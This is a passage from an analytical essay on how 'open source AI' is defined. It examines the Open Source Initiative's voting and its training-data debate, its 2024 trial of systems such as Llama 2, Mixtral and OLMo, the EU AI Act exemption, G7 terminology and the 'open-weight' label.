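OSI added up the votes and sorted the components by their totals. *Report on working group recommendations* lists training code, model architecture and parameters among the required components. Code for preparing the data was "likely required", and training datasets were only "maybe required". OSI drew its line between those two categories, which made the datasets optional. An organiser explained on OSI's forum that votes dropped sharply at that point, but OSI later said that it drew the line arbitrarily, to test a hypothesis. A sharp drop is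 a convenient cut-off, but it doesn't show that people can do without the components that got fewer votes.

The way OSI added the votes was a bigger problem. It combined each component's votes for all four freedoms, which puts a component at a disadvantage if people need it for only one of them. Suppose 20 people vote, and all of them think training data is essential for studying a model but for nothing else. The data gets 20 votes. If ten of them think the architecture is essential for all four freedoms, the architecture gets 40. But an open-source system has to grant every freedom, so a component that is essential for even one is indispensable. By that standard, all 20 voters consider the data indispensable and only ten consider the architecture indispensable. As with the panels discussed earlier, the result depends on what the organisers choose to count.

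Critics objected to the voters as well. Only the Llama 2 group could cast negative votes. In *We heard you*, a critic claimed that a lawyer from Meta had voted against requiring data every time and had cancelled other people's votes. OSI said it noticed the discrepancy only in September 2024, removed the negative votes and got the same results. It also said the votes were meant to show priorities and start a discussion, but conceded that some people had understood them as democratic representation.

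The board made the final decision. According to minutes published by the Open Source Initiative (2024), nine members met in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 27 October 2024 and adopted version 1.0 with no recorded dissent. Two members were absent. One of the nine, Justin Colannino, had also been in the Pythia group, where OSI listed his affiliation as Microsoft.

### The argument over training data

Under version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition, a developer must release the model's parameters, the complete code used to train and run it, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the training data, including anything it can't share, and say where to get whatever is public or for sale, but it doesn't have to supply the data itself.

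OSI's main argument against requiring developers to release all their training data is that people don't necessarily use it to modify a trained model, so it isn't the equivalent of source code. OSI also wants open-source AI to exist in medicine, where hospitals cannot publish patient records. Copyright law can also prevent developers from releasing data, because some countries let them train on a work but not redistribute it. OSI thinks requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

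Luca Antiga, the chief technology officer of Lightning AI, told BigDATAwire (2024) that he wished OSI had required open training data, which he regards as at least a significant part of a model's source code. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, Kühn (2024) called the release of version 1.0 of the definition a moment that software freedom advocates had "feared for decades".

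OSI has a better argument than its critics about modifying a model, but a worse one about studying it. A researcher may want to know whether a model scored well on a benchmark because its training data contained the answers. A description of the data may list the websites it came from, but she would have to search the data itself to check for the answers. OSI itself accepts that training data is important for studying a model, and study is one of the four freedoms.

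If open-source models had to include their data, however, as the critics propose, a model could lose that status without any change to its weights, code or licence, as Pythia could have. Pythia's developers published its dataset, which later faced a legal challenge in the United States and was withdrawn. *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion on OSI's forum, describes people still sharing copies informally and considers how to classify Pythia now. Parts of the dataset never had an open licence, as another forum member pointed out, so Pythia would never have qualified under a strict version of the rule.

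OSI's explanation of the requirement does not match its definition. OSI says in its FAQ that training data anyone may legally reshare "must be shared", but the definition requires only a list of the public data and where to obtain it. A developer who published the list but not the data would meet the definition but not the requirement as OSI explains it.

### Thirteen systems on trial

OSI tested drafts of the definition between May and July 2024, when volunteers reviewed 13 systems that described themselves as open. Pythia, OLMo (from the research institute AI2), Google's T5 and two models from the LLM360 project passed. OSI thought BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass if their developers changed the licences. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed.

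These results are less reliable than they look. Most volunteers couldn't finish their reviews because they couldn't find the necessary documents. The only reviewer of LLM360's models came from LLM360. OSI listed 13 systems but published no verdict on three of them, and it published a verdict on StarCoder2, which isn't on the list. Falcon's result also seems to have changed. According to the forum discussion of Pythia, Falcon failed in the preliminary results for lack of data information, but in the final list it needed only a new licence.

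The trial was also partly circular, because OSI was checking the definition against verdicts it already had in mind. It asked whether it could drop the requirement for training data and still include Pythia while excluding Grok, Phi and Llama. In Carnap's terms, this was a test of similarity to the old concept, which is a sensible way to check a draft. But it means that Llama's failure isn't independent evidence that Llama is not open source.

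OSI says that the results are "not certifications of any kind" and that it will continue to review only legal documents. This leaves a newer model's developer, and anyone else who checks, to judge whether its data information is detailed enough.

### Grades instead of a verdict

Some organisations grade openness instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) mentions the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which has three tiers. OSI took its list of components from an early version of that framework.

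The testing firm Artificial Analysis scores different aspects of openness separately. A preliminary draft of its *Openness Index V1.0* scores availability from 0, for a model that outsiders cannot reach even through an online interface, to 3, for one whose weights anyone can download. Llama 4 and OLMo 3 both score 3 for availability, but their scores for licences and data sharing can still differ.

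Separate scores help people choose a model. A hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers may care only about the weights, while a researcher studying bias needs to know about the data. But if a law gives open-source models special treatment, someone must decide which grades qualify. Stefano Maffulli, then director of the Open Source Initiative, preferred to call open source a "binary gate" in the organization's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). The two approaches are compatible because a binary definition can set a cutoff on a graded scale, as the official definition of a fever does for temperature.

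### The European exemption

EU legislators gave "open source" legal consequences before OSI finished its definition. The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some duties, mainly keeping technical documentation for regulators and supplying information to companies that build on the model. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

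Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards for open source* quotes the recital that explains which models qualify as open. Their parameters must be public, along with information about their architecture and use. Training code and detailed data information are not required, so a company can qualify without releasing what OSI requires.

The European Commission was stricter about licences in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. A licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model without paying. The Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those with restrictions that begin once a company has a certain number of users. Llama's licence has such a restriction, set at 700 million users. The Commission allows some proportionate restrictions for safety, whereas OSI requires that people be free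 to use a system for any purpose.

OSI and the Commission agree about Llama but probably not about Mixtral, because they have different purposes. OSI wants outsiders to be able to study and rebuild a system as its developers could. The EU wanted to spare developers some paperwork when their releases help research and innovation, and a company can build a useful product on Mixtral without seeing its training data.

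### What Meta and others call the models

Meta rejected OSI's definition. Meta spokesperson Faith Eischen told The Verge that there is "no single open source AI definition" and that older definitions don't capture the complexity of current models. That is a fair point about training data, but it doesn't explain Meta's limit on use by large companies, which would also disqualify ordinary software from being open source.

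Meta's usage also fits its commercial aims. Information Age's *Tech giants fall short of new open source AI standard* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saying that Llama "needs to develop into a full ecosystem of tools". Llama is open enough for that purpose, because other companies can build those tools with the weights alone and the limit excludes only the very largest competitors. But a reader who knows what "open source" means for software will expect rights that the licence withholds.

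Some of the technical press never accepted Meta's description of Llama as open source. It's FOSS wrote that Llama is "open weight at best". Others use several terms. Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth* uses "open-weight AI models", "open models" and "AI open-source activity" within a few sentences. In May 2026, Clubic's *Ce que les sept grandes puissances numériques ont décidé à Paris* complained that companies use "open source" as a marketing argument without following its rules.

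Developers don't always state a model's licence terms. *Open Source AI Discovery*, a preliminary analysis of "open" models on Hugging Face, found that more than half of its sample had an unknown licence. Many developers seem content to publish a model without a licence, although others may then have no clear right to use it. Apache 2.0 was the most popular OSI-approved licence in the sample.

OSI can object when people call open-weight models open source, but it can't stop them. Mitchell (2024), in *OSI AI*, doubted that OSI had much leverage "when new tech and new money are at stake". Ten months after its definition appeared, OSI reported that many people still said "open source AI" when they meant only that the weights were available.

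### "Open-weight" as a replacement

The term "open-weight" avoids much of the argument by naming what people can download. People who disagree about whether training data is source code can all call Mixtral an open-weight model, because the term implies nothing about the data and doesn't require changing the meaning of "open source".

The term "open weights" leaves a model's licence unclear. The G7 (2026) published a document on AI openness on 29 May 2026, the day its digital ministers approved it in Paris. The Open Source Initiative (2026) had worked with the G7 on the terms for three months. Jordan Maris, OSI's EU policy analyst, explained in a forum post (jomaris, 2026) that models with an open-source licence have "Open Weights", while those with a proprietary licence have "Weights Available". Llama's licence would put it in the second group, but Artificial Analysis lists Llama 4 under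 "Open weights", so the term already has two meanings.

OSI's definition adds a third term, "Open Source weights", for weights released with their training code and data information. Mixtral has open weights, but they don't meet that standard.

Maris said that the G7's criteria for open-source AI broadly follow OSI's but differ on training data, which developers may withhold only when publishing it is legally or technically impossible. The analyst firm RedMonk concluded from the G7 document that people will have to define open-source AI as a matter of degree, although code is either open source or not.

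The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had not revised its own definition by November 2026, when its website still listed version 1.0. The description of *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), a session at the All Things Open conference, promised recommendations to OSI's board on steps towards an updated version. OSI's *Open Source AI Salon* (2026) then announced a meeting for 21 October 2026 on the definition's effects and practical use.

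### Which verdict matters

The table applies these standards to Llama 2, Mixtral and OLMo. Artificial Analysis scored later Llama and OLMo models, but its rule gives the same result for the versions in the table. The entries for the EU and the G7 apply their criteria and are not official decisions.

| Standard | Llama 2 | Mixtral | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSI's practice for software licences | Fails | Licence passes, data unresolved | Passes |
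| OSI's 2024 trial | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Artificial Analysis, availability of weights | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| EU exemption | No | Probably | Probably |
| Its developer's usage | Open source | Open source | Open source |
| G7 terms | Weights available | Open weights | Probably open-source AI |

Only the EU exemption changes what a developer legally has to do. It matters for models that are large enough to count as general-purpose but do not pose systemic risk. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens. Using the formula given earlier, training took 6 × (7×10^10) × (2×10^12), or about 8.4×10^23 operations. This is above the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models and well below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk.

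If Meta released a similar model in the EU today with the same licence, it would have to prepare the documentation that Mistral could probably skip for Mixtral. Meta could remove the main obstacle to skipping it by deleting the user limit from the licence, without publishing any training data. Deleting the limit would not help with Llama 3 405B, which the Austrian regulator estimates is above the systemic-risk threshold.
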